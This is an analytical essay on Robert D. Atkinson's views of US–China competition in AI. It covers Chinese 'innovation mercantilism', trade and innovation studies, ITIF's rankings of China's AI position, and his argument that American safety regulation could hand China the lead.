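# Robert D. Atkinson on US–China competition in artificial intelligence

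## Who Atkinson is and how he explains China's rise

Robert D. Atkinson is an American technology-policy analyst and the founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. He argues that the Chinese state is trying to dominate the world's advanced industries, which depend on complex technology and heavy research spending and include semiconductors, aircraft, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks Chinese industrial policy could end the United States' lead in AI, and so could Americans' fear of the technology.

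Atkinson trained in city and regional planning and worked as a project director at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. According to ITIF's profile *Robert D. Atkinson*, he founded ITIF in 2006 and ran it for the next 20 years. The Obama administration appointed him to co-chair the China-U.S. Innovation Policy Experts Group at the White House science office. Daniel Castro succeeded him as president of ITIF on 4 May 2026, and Atkinson stayed on as a senior fellow.

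### Innovation mercantilism

Mercantilism is the old doctrine that a state grows strong by selling more abroad than it buys. Atkinson calls the Chinese version "innovation mercantilism", by which he means the use of state power to win advanced industries at the expense of foreign firms. In *What is Chinese "Innovation Mercantilism"* (2021), he applies the term to existing industries such as semiconductors and to future ones, including AI. He dates the policy from 2006, when the government published a long-term science plan with 402 technologies for China to master and turned to building up its own companies. Before then, he says, China mainly courted foreign manufacturers.

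Atkinson's ITIF report *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve America's Strength* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Officials attract foreign companies with the promise of Chinese customers, then press them to hand over technology as a condition of entry. Domestic firms copy and absorb that technology. Once those firms can supply the home market, the state reserves it for them, subsidises them and helps them sell abroad. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee, Atkinson (2024) took his figures for the scale of the subsidies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. It estimated that China spent at least 1.73 percent of GDP on industrial policy in 2019, about $248 billion at market exchange rates.

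Atkinson does not condemn every Chinese policy. In *Industry by Industry*, Atkinson (2021) grades 14 policies by their effect on innovation worldwide. He rates forced technology transfer, theft of intellectual property, currency manipulation, tariffs and government-allocated market shares as harmful, and support for science and engineering education as helpful. He rates research subsidies and tax breaks that favour Chinese firms as neutral, which is milder than his rhetoric suggests.

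Atkinson uses a thought experiment to challenge the view of most trade economists that cheap imports benefit the buyer, whatever made them cheap. He imagines the US Justice Department splitting American companies at random into two groups and letting one group copy patents freely, pay lower taxes and collect subsidies to buy out the other. Economists would call that ruinous for innovation, and he asks why they call it ordinary trade when the two groups are in different countries.

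### How a subsidised rival cuts into research

The argument rests on increasing returns to scale in these industries. A maker of chips, drugs or jets spends enormous sums before it sells anything and comparatively little on each further unit, so its average cost falls as sales grow. Atkinson (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in July that scale brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of research. A company that loses sales to a rival therefore has less to spend on research. His example is the state-owned Chinese planemaker COMAC. When it sells a jet in the West, Boeing loses revenue it could have put into its next aircraft, and COMAC advances more slowly when it fails to make such sales.

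In a hypothetical example, a firm spends $10 billion to develop a product and $50 to make each unit, which it sells for $160. It sets aside 20 percent of revenue for research on the product's successor.

| | 200 million units sold | 100 million units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| Total cost | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Average cost per unit | $100 | $150 |
| Profit | $12 billion | $1 billion |
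| Research budget (20 percent of revenue) | $6.4 billion | $3.2 billion |

When sales halve, the research budget also halves, but profit falls by more than 90 percent, so investors have much less reason to fund another product. If competition pushes the price down to $140, the firm loses $1 billion on sales of 100 million units. A rival with the same costs and sales loses the same amount. In an ordinary market, one of them would eventually give up, but the rival can keep going if a government covers its loss.

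So far this shows harm to one firm. Whether the world as a whole loses research depends on what the rival does with its revenue. Suppose it picks up the missing 100 million sales at $160 and also spends 20 percent on research: the combined budget is still $6.4 billion. If it spends only 10 percent, the total drops to $4.8 billion. The claim of global harm thus needs Chinese firms to do less research, or worse research, per dollar of sales than the firms they displace. (There is also some waste in paying the development cost twice, which Atkinson mentions.)

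In *Industry by Industry* (2021), Atkinson grants that global innovation could rise if the Chinese firms were more inventive than their competitors, but he argues that they lagged in all five industries he examined. In 2024 he told the House committee that Chinese companies had already pulled ahead in some advanced industries. The better they get, the harder it is to maintain that their growth slows innovation for everybody. He can still argue that it weakens the United States, and his later work relies much more heavily on that argument.

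### The evidence on trade and innovation

Competition can also make a firm try harder. Kenneth Arrow argued that competitive markets give companies more reason to innovate, whereas Joseph Schumpeter thought companies needed the profits of temporary market power to afford it. Atkinson follows later economists who combined the two views in an inverted-U curve. More competition raises innovation when a market is close to monopoly, but past some point margins become too thin to pay for research and innovation falls. He puts normal trade on the rising side of the curve and mercantilist competition on the falling side. (Both of his papers on the subject swap "left" and "right" at one point, but this is clearly what he means.) The curve does not show where a given industry sits, so settling the dispute requires data.

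In *Innovation Drag*, Atkinson (2020) reviewed the econometric studies, most of which cover the years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The best known is by David Autor and four co-authors, who traced the effect of Chinese import competition on American patents, by firm and by class of technology, up to 2013. Firms exposed to the imports patented less, and their sales, profits and research spending also fell. Autor's team attributed about 40 percent of the slowdown in patenting between 1991–1999 and 1999–2007 to Chinese competition.

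Canadian data show a similar pattern. Using firm-level records, Myeongwan Kim estimated that each one-percentage-point rise in Chinese imports' share of domestic consumption cut the growth of a firm's research spending by about one percentage point. The effect was clearest among small firms and was not statistically significant at the usual level for large ones. The total effect was modest, accounting for about 7 percent of the fall in Canadian manufacturers' research spending between 2005 and 2010, or about C$92 million a year.

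Jan Bena and Elena Simintzi instead studied process innovation, meaning improvements in how firms make things. They found that American investment in process innovation was 25 percent lower than it would have been without a 1999 trade agreement between the United States and China. This supports Atkinson's conclusion more than his mechanism. The American firms invested less because access to cheap Chinese labour gave them less reason to automate, not because they had run out of money for research.

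Several economists found the opposite. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen studied 12 European countries from 2000 to 2007 and attributed almost 15 percent of the increase in patenting, information technology and productivity to China. Low-tech firms shrank or closed, while the survivors innovated more. Ujjayant Chakravorty and two colleagues found that American manufacturers facing more Chinese imports filed more patents, with each patent weighted by its citations. In South Korea, JaeBin Ahn and colleagues associated a 10 percent rise in the Chinese import share with 1.58 percent more patent applications per firm.

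Atkinson answers each, though some answers are stronger than others. He counters the European result by citing Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau, who reran the analysis and found that the gain disappeared once they allowed for each sector's own trend or for firms' earlier patenting. Their finding seriously weakens that result. He notes that the American study stops in 2006 and that its effect appears mostly in low-tech trades such as textiles and toys. For Korea, he suggests that a steady trade surplus with China gave firms new customers to replace those they lost. This is plausible and would fit his theory, but he does not test it.

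Atkinson has more difficulty answering Rui Xu and Kaiji Gong, who found that a 10-point rise in import competition cut research spending by 6.4 percent in the average exposed American firm and by 7.3 percent in high-tech firms. They also found that research moved to more productive companies and into services, and concluded that this shift offset the average loss across their sample. Atkinson replies that in 2007 the shift offset only 57 percent of the loss in the exposed industries, and he doubts that a computer scientist who leaves a manufacturer for a hedge fund adds much to innovation. He may be right, but his doubt rests on a judgement about which research is worth having, which the data cannot settle.

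Atkinson himself raises a deeper difficulty, which is that none of the studies separates imports made cheap by subsidies from imports made cheap by low Chinese wages. They measure the effects of Chinese competition, and he attributes those effects to Chinese policy because earlier trade with poor countries seems to have helped. Andrew Bernard, Bradford Jensen and Peter Schott found that American plants shifted towards more skilled and capital-intensive products between 1977 and 1997. But China's exports also grew much faster and larger than those of earlier low-wage competitors, and that alone might have pushed industries over the top of the curve. The evidence on shipbuilding is clearer because Myrto Kalouptsidi estimated the subsidies directly. They lowered Chinese yards' costs by 13 to 20 percent, and without them China's market share would have been less than half as large. However, her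 result is about market share, not innovation.

The five case studies in *Industry by Industry* try to fill the gap by estimating what would have happened without the Chinese firms. Atkinson reports that if Ericsson and Nokia had made all the sales of their Chinese competitors Huawei and ZTE, the industry would spend 20 percent more on research and hold 75 percent more essential patents for 5G mobile networks. If Chinese chipmakers had 80 percent less market share, there would be 5,000 more American semiconductor patents a year. Foreign builders of high-speed trains would have more than tripled their patents, but that amounts to only 13 more in five years. The estimates assume that foreign firms would have won the sales and kept spending about the usual share of revenue on research, which is the point in dispute.

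Solar panels are the most instructive of the five examples because they show both harm and benefit. China's share of world solar cell production rose from 14 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2013. Many innovative foreign makers went out of business, and patenting dropped sharply after 2011. Panels also became far cheaper over the same years, and Atkinson concedes that this was partly because the giant Chinese producers got much better at making them.

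### Does the mechanism fit AI?

Neither the econometric studies nor the case studies cover AI, but Atkinson's cost argument extends to it. *China's "Innovation Mercantilism" Reduces the Rate of Global Innovation* (Atkinson, 2021) lists software among the industries with high fixed and low marginal costs. A developer of frontier models, the most capable at any given time, also spends heavily on training before the first customer pays. Because every answer uses computing power, average cost falls less steeply with use than it does for ordinary software, but it still falls.

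Open-weight models are a bigger complication. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the trained parameters of many of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying the developer. In the invented example, suppose a free alternative lowers the price from $160 to $60. The firm then earns only $10 per unit above the cost of making it, so it would need a billion sales to recover its $10 billion. At 200 million sales, it loses $8 billion. A free model could therefore hurt American developers badly, more by lowering prices than by taking market share.

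But it would not do so in quite the way Atkinson describes. He told the House committee in 2024 that markets for advanced industries are largely fixed in the short run, so $50 billion in new sales for Chinese telecom firms is $50 billion lost to Western ones. A company that gives its model away does not collect that kind of revenue. Most of the money stays with users, including American companies that build products on the free model. Free releases also spread technology from China to other countries, whereas innovation mercantilism brings foreign technology into China. American firms, most prominently Meta, have published open-weight models too, so the practice is hardly mercantilist in itself. To show that China's releases are mercantilist, Atkinson would need evidence that state money or a protected home market pays for them.

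In AI, research also depends less closely on sales. Investors have been willing to fund training far ahead of revenue, and while they do, losing sales does not directly reduce research. If investors grew cautious, lost sales would reduce it much more.

### What Atkinson says is at stake

The case concerns power as well as innovation worldwide. The central concept in the argument about power is "national economic power industries", which ITIF used to call "national power industries". The page for ITIF's *National Economic Power Conference* (2026), which Atkinson opened in November, describes them as advanced, internationally traded industries that are the foundation of economic strength and national security.

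ITIF's *Assessing the Clout of US National Power Industries vs. China* (2026) explains the idea by contrasting Christmas tinsel with medicine. China has a near-monopoly on tinsel and nobody minds, but a cutoff of the active ingredients in medicines would be a disaster. ITIF sorted the 970 industries in the standard North American classification and counted 216, about 22 percent, as power industries. A handful make weapons. The largest group is "dual-use", with both civilian and military customers, such as semiconductors and machine tools. The rest are "enabling" industries like car-making, whose suppliers and skilled workers the others depend on. ITIF singles out power industries because many need global sales to survive, and once a country has lost the factories and know-how, rebuilding them is slow and very expensive. The sorting is imprecise in places. The report gives window and door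 production as an example of an industry with no strategic importance, but later lists metal windows and doors among the most vulnerable power industries.

*Marshaling National Power Industries* lists AI systems among the national power industries. At a House Oversight roundtable on 16 April 2026, Atkinson stressed that AI is also a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy can use. In his comments, which ITIF published, he calculated that productivity growth one percentage point a year above the baseline would make the American economy 22 percent larger by 2045 than it would otherwise be. The figure comes from compounding the extra point over 20 years, and how much of that point AI would deliver is an open question.

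At the same roundtable, Atkinson said that if China "wins the AI race", it would gain "techno-economic leverage" over the United States and its military would probably have superior weapons. He gave no argument for either claim in the published comments, but he gave some in his 2024 testimony. He warned that a China ahead in advanced industries could threaten to cut off supplies, much as the United States does with sanctions, and that its armed forces would have the world's best technology to draw on. Rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, show that the threat to supplies is real. According to ITIF, Washington relaxed export controls on chips and jet engines in 2025 in return for Chinese supplies of these metals.

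It is less clear that AI would give China the kind of leverage that rare earths do, because a country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. China would have to withhold newer models, services running on Chinese computers, or the hardware that AI runs on. The argument about weapons does not depend on withholding anything, but it assumes that a lead in commercial AI carries over to the battlefield. Supporting that assumption would require evidence about armies as well as companies.

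Atkinson does not think AI would decide the contest. He told the House committee that the industries of the future are too small and too narrow to sustain national power, and that the United States "cannot win wars with data and molecules". His 2025 report criticises people he calls "innovationists", who would let China have solar panels and electric cars because they think America can dominate AI and quantum computing instead. He points out that Americans invented televisions, solar panels and batteries, but production went abroad anyway. On 20 November 2026, when AI dominated the technology debate in Washington, he published an article titled "AI, AI, AI... Yes, But America Focus on Other Advanced Industries, Too". In the summary on his ITIF page, he agrees that AI matters but argues that competing with China also requires attention to other advanced industries.

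## What Atkinson's reports measure and where they place China in AI

ITIF has measured China's progress in innovation first with national statistics and then industry by industry. Its 2019 report compared China with the United States on 36 indicators. A 2023 report used 22 and put China's total innovation output in 2020 at 139 percent of the American level, or 75 percent after adjusting for size.

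The two percentages measure different things. A country with four times its neighbour's population and twice as many patents has 200 percent of the neighbour's total but only 50 percent of its patents per person. The adjusted figure shows how inventive a country is for its size, and by that measure China was still well behind the United States in 2020. The total shows how much Chinese innovation American firms face. Atkinson uses totals when he writes about the threat to industry because, as he explained in 2024, companies compete with other companies and not with a whole country.

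That reason also counts against using national totals, at least in AI. A few companies build the frontier models, and a thousand small Chinese AI firms could add substantially to the national total even if none of them could train such a model.

### How the 2024 study ranked ten industries

Indicators also cannot show whether a firm is inventing or copying. ITIF's Hamilton Center, which works on industrial strategy, examined that question in a larger, 20-month study, and Atkinson (2024) reported the results in *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*. As a rough rule, he counted an innovation as leading-edge if a firm produced it within a year of its first appearance anywhere in the world and a significant part of the product was new.

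ITIF used three methods. It gathered the usual statistics on patents, papers and research spending, a method Atkinson calls the "least useful" of the three. It also chose 44 companies, mostly at random, from the 679 Chinese companies among the world's 2,500 biggest research spenders. Native Chinese speakers studied the annual reports and analysts' notes for these 44, and ITIF's experts then scored each company from 1 (a complete copier) to 10 (at or beyond the leading edge). The average score was 6, which ITIF interprets as perhaps two years behind. For the industry studies, ITIF relied mainly on interviews and roundtables with anonymous specialists, most of them outside China.

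| China's position in 2024 | Industries |
|---|---|
| Ahead | Nuclear power |
| Level | Electric vehicles and batteries |
| Near the lead | Robotics, displays, AI, quantum computing |
| Behind | Chemicals, machine tools, semiconductors, biotechnology |

ITIF called China's progress rapid in eight of the ten industries and modest in semiconductors and quantum computing. Atkinson expected Chinese firms to equal or pass Western ones in many industries within a decade or so.

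ITIF did much more than count patents, but the study's categories are loose. ITIF set no threshold for "near the lead". It put robotics in that category even though one expert said that many Chinese robots were only 80 percent as good as the best foreign ones, and another said that China was behind in the software. Those robots sell because they are much cheaper. A company can win a lot of business through low prices while remaining well behind technically, and the ranking does not separate sales from technical ability. Atkinson also concedes that Chinese firms may exaggerate their achievements to impress shareholders and the Communist Party, or hide them for security reasons, and that outsiders have a limited view of what happens inside the firms.

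### The verdict on AI

Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, scored 8, one of the five highest marks among the 44 companies. Hodan Omaar, a policy manager at ITIF, provided fuller evidence on AI in a separate case study published in August 2024. The study draws on a close look at two leading AI companies, interviews, a roundtable, and data on papers, patents, talent and infrastructure.

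In *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, Omaar (2024) found that China led the world in the number of AI papers, although American papers attracted more citations and involved private companies more often. Four of China's best-known AI start-ups, including Zhipu and Moonshot AI, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. ITIF also reported that Chinese language models were closing the gap with American ones and that some did very well on bilingual tests. China had less private investment, but Omaar thought state funds effectively supported promising firms in regions that investors neglected. Omaar judged that American export controls had done little to hold China back and encouraged it to build its own technology.

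The report is less consistent on how close China was. Omaar described the two countries as "neck and neck" in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but also called the United States the global leader in AI development. As an example of Americans copying Chinese work, Omaar cited a Stanford model that closely resembled one built by Tsinghua researchers and the company ModelBest. Yet ModelBest's co-founder, Liu Zhiyuan, acknowledged a significant gap between Chinese models and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the previous year. "Near the lead" was a fair summary of this mixed evidence. Omaar predicted that it was only a matter of time before China caught up, but gave no date.

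### Papers and models in 2026

In his April 2026 comments to the House roundtable, which ITIF published, Atkinson said that the United States had produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30. He also said that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers had risen from 33 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2024. In his July Senate testimony, *Measuring What Matters*, Atkinson (2026) gave the two countries' shares of all AI publications and citations.

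The figures come from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), and match those in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026).

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
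| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |

In April, Atkinson left out that the United States still had the most papers in the top 100. In July he gave both countries' totals but described them as papers in "the top 100 journals", whereas Stanford HAI counted the 100 most-cited papers wherever they appeared. Stanford HAI also credits a paper to every country represented among its authors, so a joint Chinese and American paper adds one to each total. Even so, the American lead shrank from 31 papers to five in three years.

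The share of all publications is a much weaker guide. By that measure India, with 7.6 percent, was ahead of the United States, which is generally considered stronger in AI. Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39 percent of the papers, more than the Chinese and American shares combined. Citations give a better idea of influence. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers suggests that the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one, though the missing affiliations make this a rough figure.

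A bigger problem is that the leading companies now publish less of what they know. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, while companies built more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025. Several of the most advanced developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose details such as the size of their training data. Paper counts therefore miss much of the most advanced work, and the companies doing that work are mostly American.

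Counting models is a more relevant measure. The research group Epoch AI selects them by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates. But each model counts once, however good it is. OpenAI had 19 models on the list in 2025 and Alibaba had 11, but these counts don't show which company's best model was better. Epoch AI also keeps adding models to past years. Stanford HAI now reports 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, but the ratio is still about five to three.

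### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

In his testimony, Atkinson sorts the evidence on innovation into inputs (chiefly money and researchers), outputs (papers and patents) and outcomes (effects on production, exports and productivity). For AI, inputs indicate a country's capacity to build the next models, outputs indicate how active its researchers are, and outcomes could show whether AI is benefiting the economy, but none of the three measures what a model can do.

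China leads the United States on the two main research inputs, spending and researchers. Atkinson reported that China spent $1.03 trillion on research and development in 2024, against $1.01 trillion in the United States, adjusted for price differences. China had 3 million researchers in 2023, against 1.7 million in the United States. Among the world's 2,500 biggest corporate research spenders, American firms invested 13 percent more than Chinese firms, adjusted for the cost of researchers. When Atkinson excluded biopharmaceuticals and software, Chinese firms invested 6 percent more. That comparison may be useful for manufacturing, but it leaves out much of the AI industry because it excludes software.

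The adjustment for researchers' pay also makes China look stronger in AI than it is. Lower salaries make a research budget go further, but they do not make the chips for training frontier models cheaper. ITIF (2026) calculated that American firms in nine advanced sectors spent $675 billion on research in 2024 and Chinese firms $165 billion, before any adjustment.

Atkinson's testimony lists venture capital among the outputs, although it is an input. He told the senators that in 2025 China had 1.9 times as much venture capital investment as the United States in dollars, and 3.9 times as much after adjusting for purchasing power. His footnote cites *The OECD Start-ups Database*, a 2026 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) by Marius Berger and colleagues. Another OECD publication, *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, makes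 the claim very hard to believe. It puts worldwide venture capital in 2025 at $427 billion, of which $194 billion went to American AI firms alone. If China had received 1.9 times even that $194 billion, its total would have been $369 billion, and the two countries together would have exceeded the world total by $136 billion.

The two OECD publications use different databases, but that probably doesn't explain such a large discrepancy. IO+'s *OECD launches startup database tracking 4.5 million companies* (2026), a news report on the paper Atkinson cites, describes North America and Europe as dominating start-up funding. Atkinson didn't simply swap the two countries either, because adjusting for purchasing power raises the Chinese figure, which would shrink an American lead of 1.9 rather than increase it to 3.9.

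The United States clearly leads China in AI investment. The OECD put venture investment in Chinese AI firms at $13.9 billion in 2025, about a fourteenth of the American amount. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* (2026) reports a wider gap in Stanford's data on all private AI investment, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but notes that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Venture capital figures also exclude what large companies such as Alibaba spend on their own models. China's actual disadvantage is probably smaller than these ratios suggest, though still large.

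Among the outcomes, Atkinson mistakenly gave the American trade deficit with China in advanced technology products as $93 billion, then correctly gave it as $69 billion in the next item. Both footnotes cite ITIF's *The Alarming Performance of US Advanced Technology Product Trade* (2026), by Trelysa Long, which puts the 2024 deficit with China at $69 billion. The $93 billion was the deficit with all countries other than China, Japan, South Korea, Mexico and those in the European Union.

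Long's report also attributes less of the decline to China than Atkinson's testimony implies. Across nine groups of products, the American balance went from a surplus of $29 billion in 2014 to a deficit of $300 billion in 2024. The deficit with China widened by only $10 billion, while the balance with the European Union worsened by about $71 billion. ITIF concludes that China was not the main cause, although some goods from other countries may be Chinese products shipped through those countries or products of Chinese-owned factories there. It also cautions that these are not conventional trade balances, because imports and exports use different product codes.

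Neither deficit measures AI well. The data cover goods such as computers and chips, but not chatbot subscriptions. When American companies build data centres with imported equipment, their investment in AI adds to the deficit. The other main outcome is China's share of world production, which is nearly a quarter across ten advanced industries, seven of which China leads. But the category closest to AI, information technology and information services, was one of the three that the United States led in ITIF's 2020 figures, with 36 percent of world output.

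### Is China still near the lead?

In July 2026, Atkinson repeated the 2024 ranking without giving its date, with AI still labeled "near". AI changes quickly, so a label that is nearly two years old needs checking against newer and more direct evidence.

It holds up well on the quality of models. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's top model was 2.7 percent ahead. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China has the best open-weight models.

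A lag measured in months can understate the difference in capability, however. If the length of the tasks that AI can handle doubled every four months, a developer eight months behind would have models that could handle tasks only a quarter as long. Comparing public models also leaves out the stronger ones that leading American companies have built but not released.

China may well be ahead in putting AI to industrial use. In April, Atkinson said it led in the "AI of Things", meaning AI built into connected machines and devices, but he gave no figures. The closest figure, from CIW, is that China accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. That shows a huge market for automation and plenty of places to use AI, but it is only indirect evidence of AI use, since many industrial robots repeat a fixed programme.

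China is far behind the United States in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China. The country has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more power for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and a developer can spread some work over several sites. Still, having many chips close together helps a company train very large models.

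Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this handicap. Computing power may matter less than Americans suppose, or following may take fewer resources than leading, because a follower already knows which methods work and can learn from the leader's products. If the second explanation is right, China would find it easier to stay close than to take the lead.

The movement of researchers is better evidence for Atkinson's concern. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. If that decline continues, it will weaken one of the main American advantages, whatever happens with chips.

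"Near the lead" is still a reasonable description of China's models, but it overstates the country's position in computing power and may understate its position in industrial use. Atkinson's argument would be stronger if he assessed the three separately, because a country could remain months behind in models for years and still gain a great deal from using them.

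## The argument that safety regulation would hand China the lead

Atkinson sees Chinese policy as a danger, but he also worries that Americans will hold AI back out of fear while China continues to develop it. He makes this argument in five steps across separate texts from 2026.

1. **Fear of AI leads to restrictive rules and public resistance.** In "Techno-Doom Panics Are Wired Into Our Brains" (8 October), summarised on his ITIF page, Atkinson argues that people react to uncertainty with fear before reason catches up.
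2. **Rules and resistance slow the development and use of AI.** In "Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 7" (21 September), he calls the American regulatory state "a major headwind" for industries competing with China. In "US No Longer Embraces Innovation: China Does" (15 October), he blames conflicting rulebooks and resistance to new technology.
3. **China does not slow down.** The October article makes this claim in its title. In his July testimony, Atkinson also quoted the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, who expects competition for technological dominance to become "unprecedentedly fierce".
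4. **The lead therefore passes to China.** He told the House roundtable in April that American leadership in AI "is not assured".
5. **Losing the lead would do more harm than the rules prevent.** In ITIF's *Without Fundamental Policy Change US Risks Losing Techno-Economic-Trade War With China* (2026), he warns that the country would lose key industries along with the "freedom of action and security that come with them".

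The "Techno-Economic War" series covers every industry that Atkinson considers strategic, so its criticism of regulation is not specifically about AI safety. A slow factory permit can hurt a chipmaker, but that is not evidence of what it costs to test a language model.

The final step also requires comparing the harm that a particular safety rule would prevent with the benefits it would delay, and Atkinson's texts do not make that comparison. On 3 October he spoke at George Washington University against the motion "This House believes the risks of artificial intelligence outweigh its benefits", in a debate announced in ITIF's *Debate* (2026), but the motion concerned AI as a whole. Someone can reject that motion and still support a safety rule, just as most people think aviation does more good than harm and still want aircraft inspected.

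### How afraid are Americans?

Atkinson has good evidence that Americans are wary. In April he cited polls in which two-thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 42 percent expected more drawbacks than benefits, whereas 88 percent of people in China expected more benefits. "I firmly believe China is right about that," he said in comments that ITIF published. Comparing American pessimists with Chinese optimists exaggerates the contrast, but the gap is still wide, since at most 12 percent of the Chinese respondents could have expected more drawbacks.

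It is harder to infer people's views on safety rules from these polls. People who worry about their jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation without having an opinion on how developers test their models. People who oppose a data centre may be thinking of their electricity bill. An instinct for fear also doesn't show that a particular fear is mistaken, since people are quick to fear snakes and some snakes are venomous.

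### What Atkinson wants the government to do

In *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War* (Atkinson, 2026), Atkinson writes that it is too late for the United States to win the wider economic contest, because China is too big and advancing too fast, but that fundamental policy changes could still prevent defeat. In *Part 7* he proposes a "national developmentalist" approach to regulation that would judge rules partly by their effect on strategic industries, rather than simply calling for less government.

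Much of the programme concerns money. Federal support for research has fallen from 1.86 percent of GDP at the height of the Cold War to about 0.62 percent. In July, Atkinson suggested to the Senate subcommittee that Congress could reserve any increase in funding for applied research in national economic power industries. He argued that most of the benefit of basic research goes to other countries for free, while more of the benefit of applied research stays at home. He would raise engineering's share of federal research funding from about 15 percent to at least 30 percent, and give companies a 40 percent tax credit for research they fund at universities and federal laboratories.

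Atkinson also wants to influence how companies invest their own money. In *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 3* (2026), he calls this the most important area of policy in the contest and proposes changing firms' incentives to favour long-term investment in strategic industries. *Part 8* adds that Washington needs more staff and expertise to analyse industries and run such programmes.

The programme also includes a good deal of new regulation. Atkinson told the senators that Congress should stop Chinese funding of research at American universities and restrict Chinese nationals' access to postdoctoral posts. Universities would have to disclose each research partnership in China as it forms and get approval from the National Science Foundation for any work with a Chinese university on dual-use technologies, which include AI.

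He is more careful about students and opposes cutting off the flow from China. He cites a study of 100 Chinese AI researchers who were studying in the United States in 2019, 87 of whom were still there in 2025. In another survey, though, only 43 percent of Chinese students intended to stay. He favours closer screening and visa bans for students from institutions with links to trade-secret theft. Those measures could protect some American knowledge but could also deter researchers the country needs, at a time when far fewer AI researchers are moving there.

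Atkinson's proposals for universities are hard to reconcile with a general objection to precautionary regulation, which restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm. Officials can currently add a foreign organisation to the Commerce Department's export blacklist only if they have "specific and articulable facts" about its conduct. Atkinson considers that standard outdated and wants universities to seek permission even when no such facts exist. He could reply that China is a known adversary and that an AI catastrophe is speculative. That is a reasonable answer, but it bases his objection to AI safety rules on how likely the harm is rather than on a principle that governments should never act early.

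### Which rules would cost the lead?

A pause on frontier AI development would do the most to close the gap between the United States and China. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to temporarily pause advanced AI development. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

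How far a pause would set the United States back depends on the size of its lead and on what China does in the meantime. In June, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). The calculation below shows how long a lead of that size would last. In the last column, Chinese developers slow down half as much as American ones because they depend partly on American advances.

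| American frontier research | China keeps its full speed | China slows half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 6–9 months | 12–18 months |
| Runs at half speed | 12–18 months | 2–3 years |
| Runs 10 percent slower | 5–7½ years | 10–15 years |

On these assumptions, Atkinson is right that a long pause observed only by the United States would hand China the lead. He would be wrong about a rule that slowed research by a few percent, since the US lead would last for years and Congress could repeal the rule long before the lead was gone. A licensing system could fall anywhere in the table, depending on how quickly the regulator answered applications. Answering within weeks would cause a short delay, while taking a year would amount to a pause.

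Rules that require testing and disclosure usually delay a model's release without slowing the research behind it. If a law made every developer test a finished model for a month before selling it, each model would reach customers a month late, but the company could train the next one in the meantime, so the delays would not accumulate. A lead of six to nine months in released models would shrink once, to between five and eight months. It would shrink further only if testing took researchers or computers away from the next model.

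California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They do not need anyone's approval first. Almost a year later, American companies still have the strongest models, so the law has not made them lose the lead. However, the law is light, and nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without it. Evidence that safety rules have slowed American frontier research is thin, and Atkinson offered none in his remarks to Congress in April and July.

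Even within ITIF, opposing a ban does not mean opposing every safety rule. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), Daniel Castro, now ITIF's president, opposed outlawing superintelligence but supported incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems.

Limits on use, such as restrictions on AI in hiring or medicine, mainly affect adoption. There is some evidence that regulation delays adoption, although it comes from European privacy law. In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after Ireland's data regulator objected to the company's plan to train models on users' public posts. Meta launched the assistant there about nine months later, in March 2025, and continued its research in the meantime.

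Atkinson's figure of a 22 percent larger economy by 2045 can be used to estimate roughly what such delays could cost. If rules postponed all of the extra growth by one year, the gain by 2045 would be 21 percent. The difference is about 1 percent of GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year in an economy of today's size. That cost is high if a rule prevents little harm, but low if it prevents a disaster. Most limits on use cover only a few activities and would cost far less.

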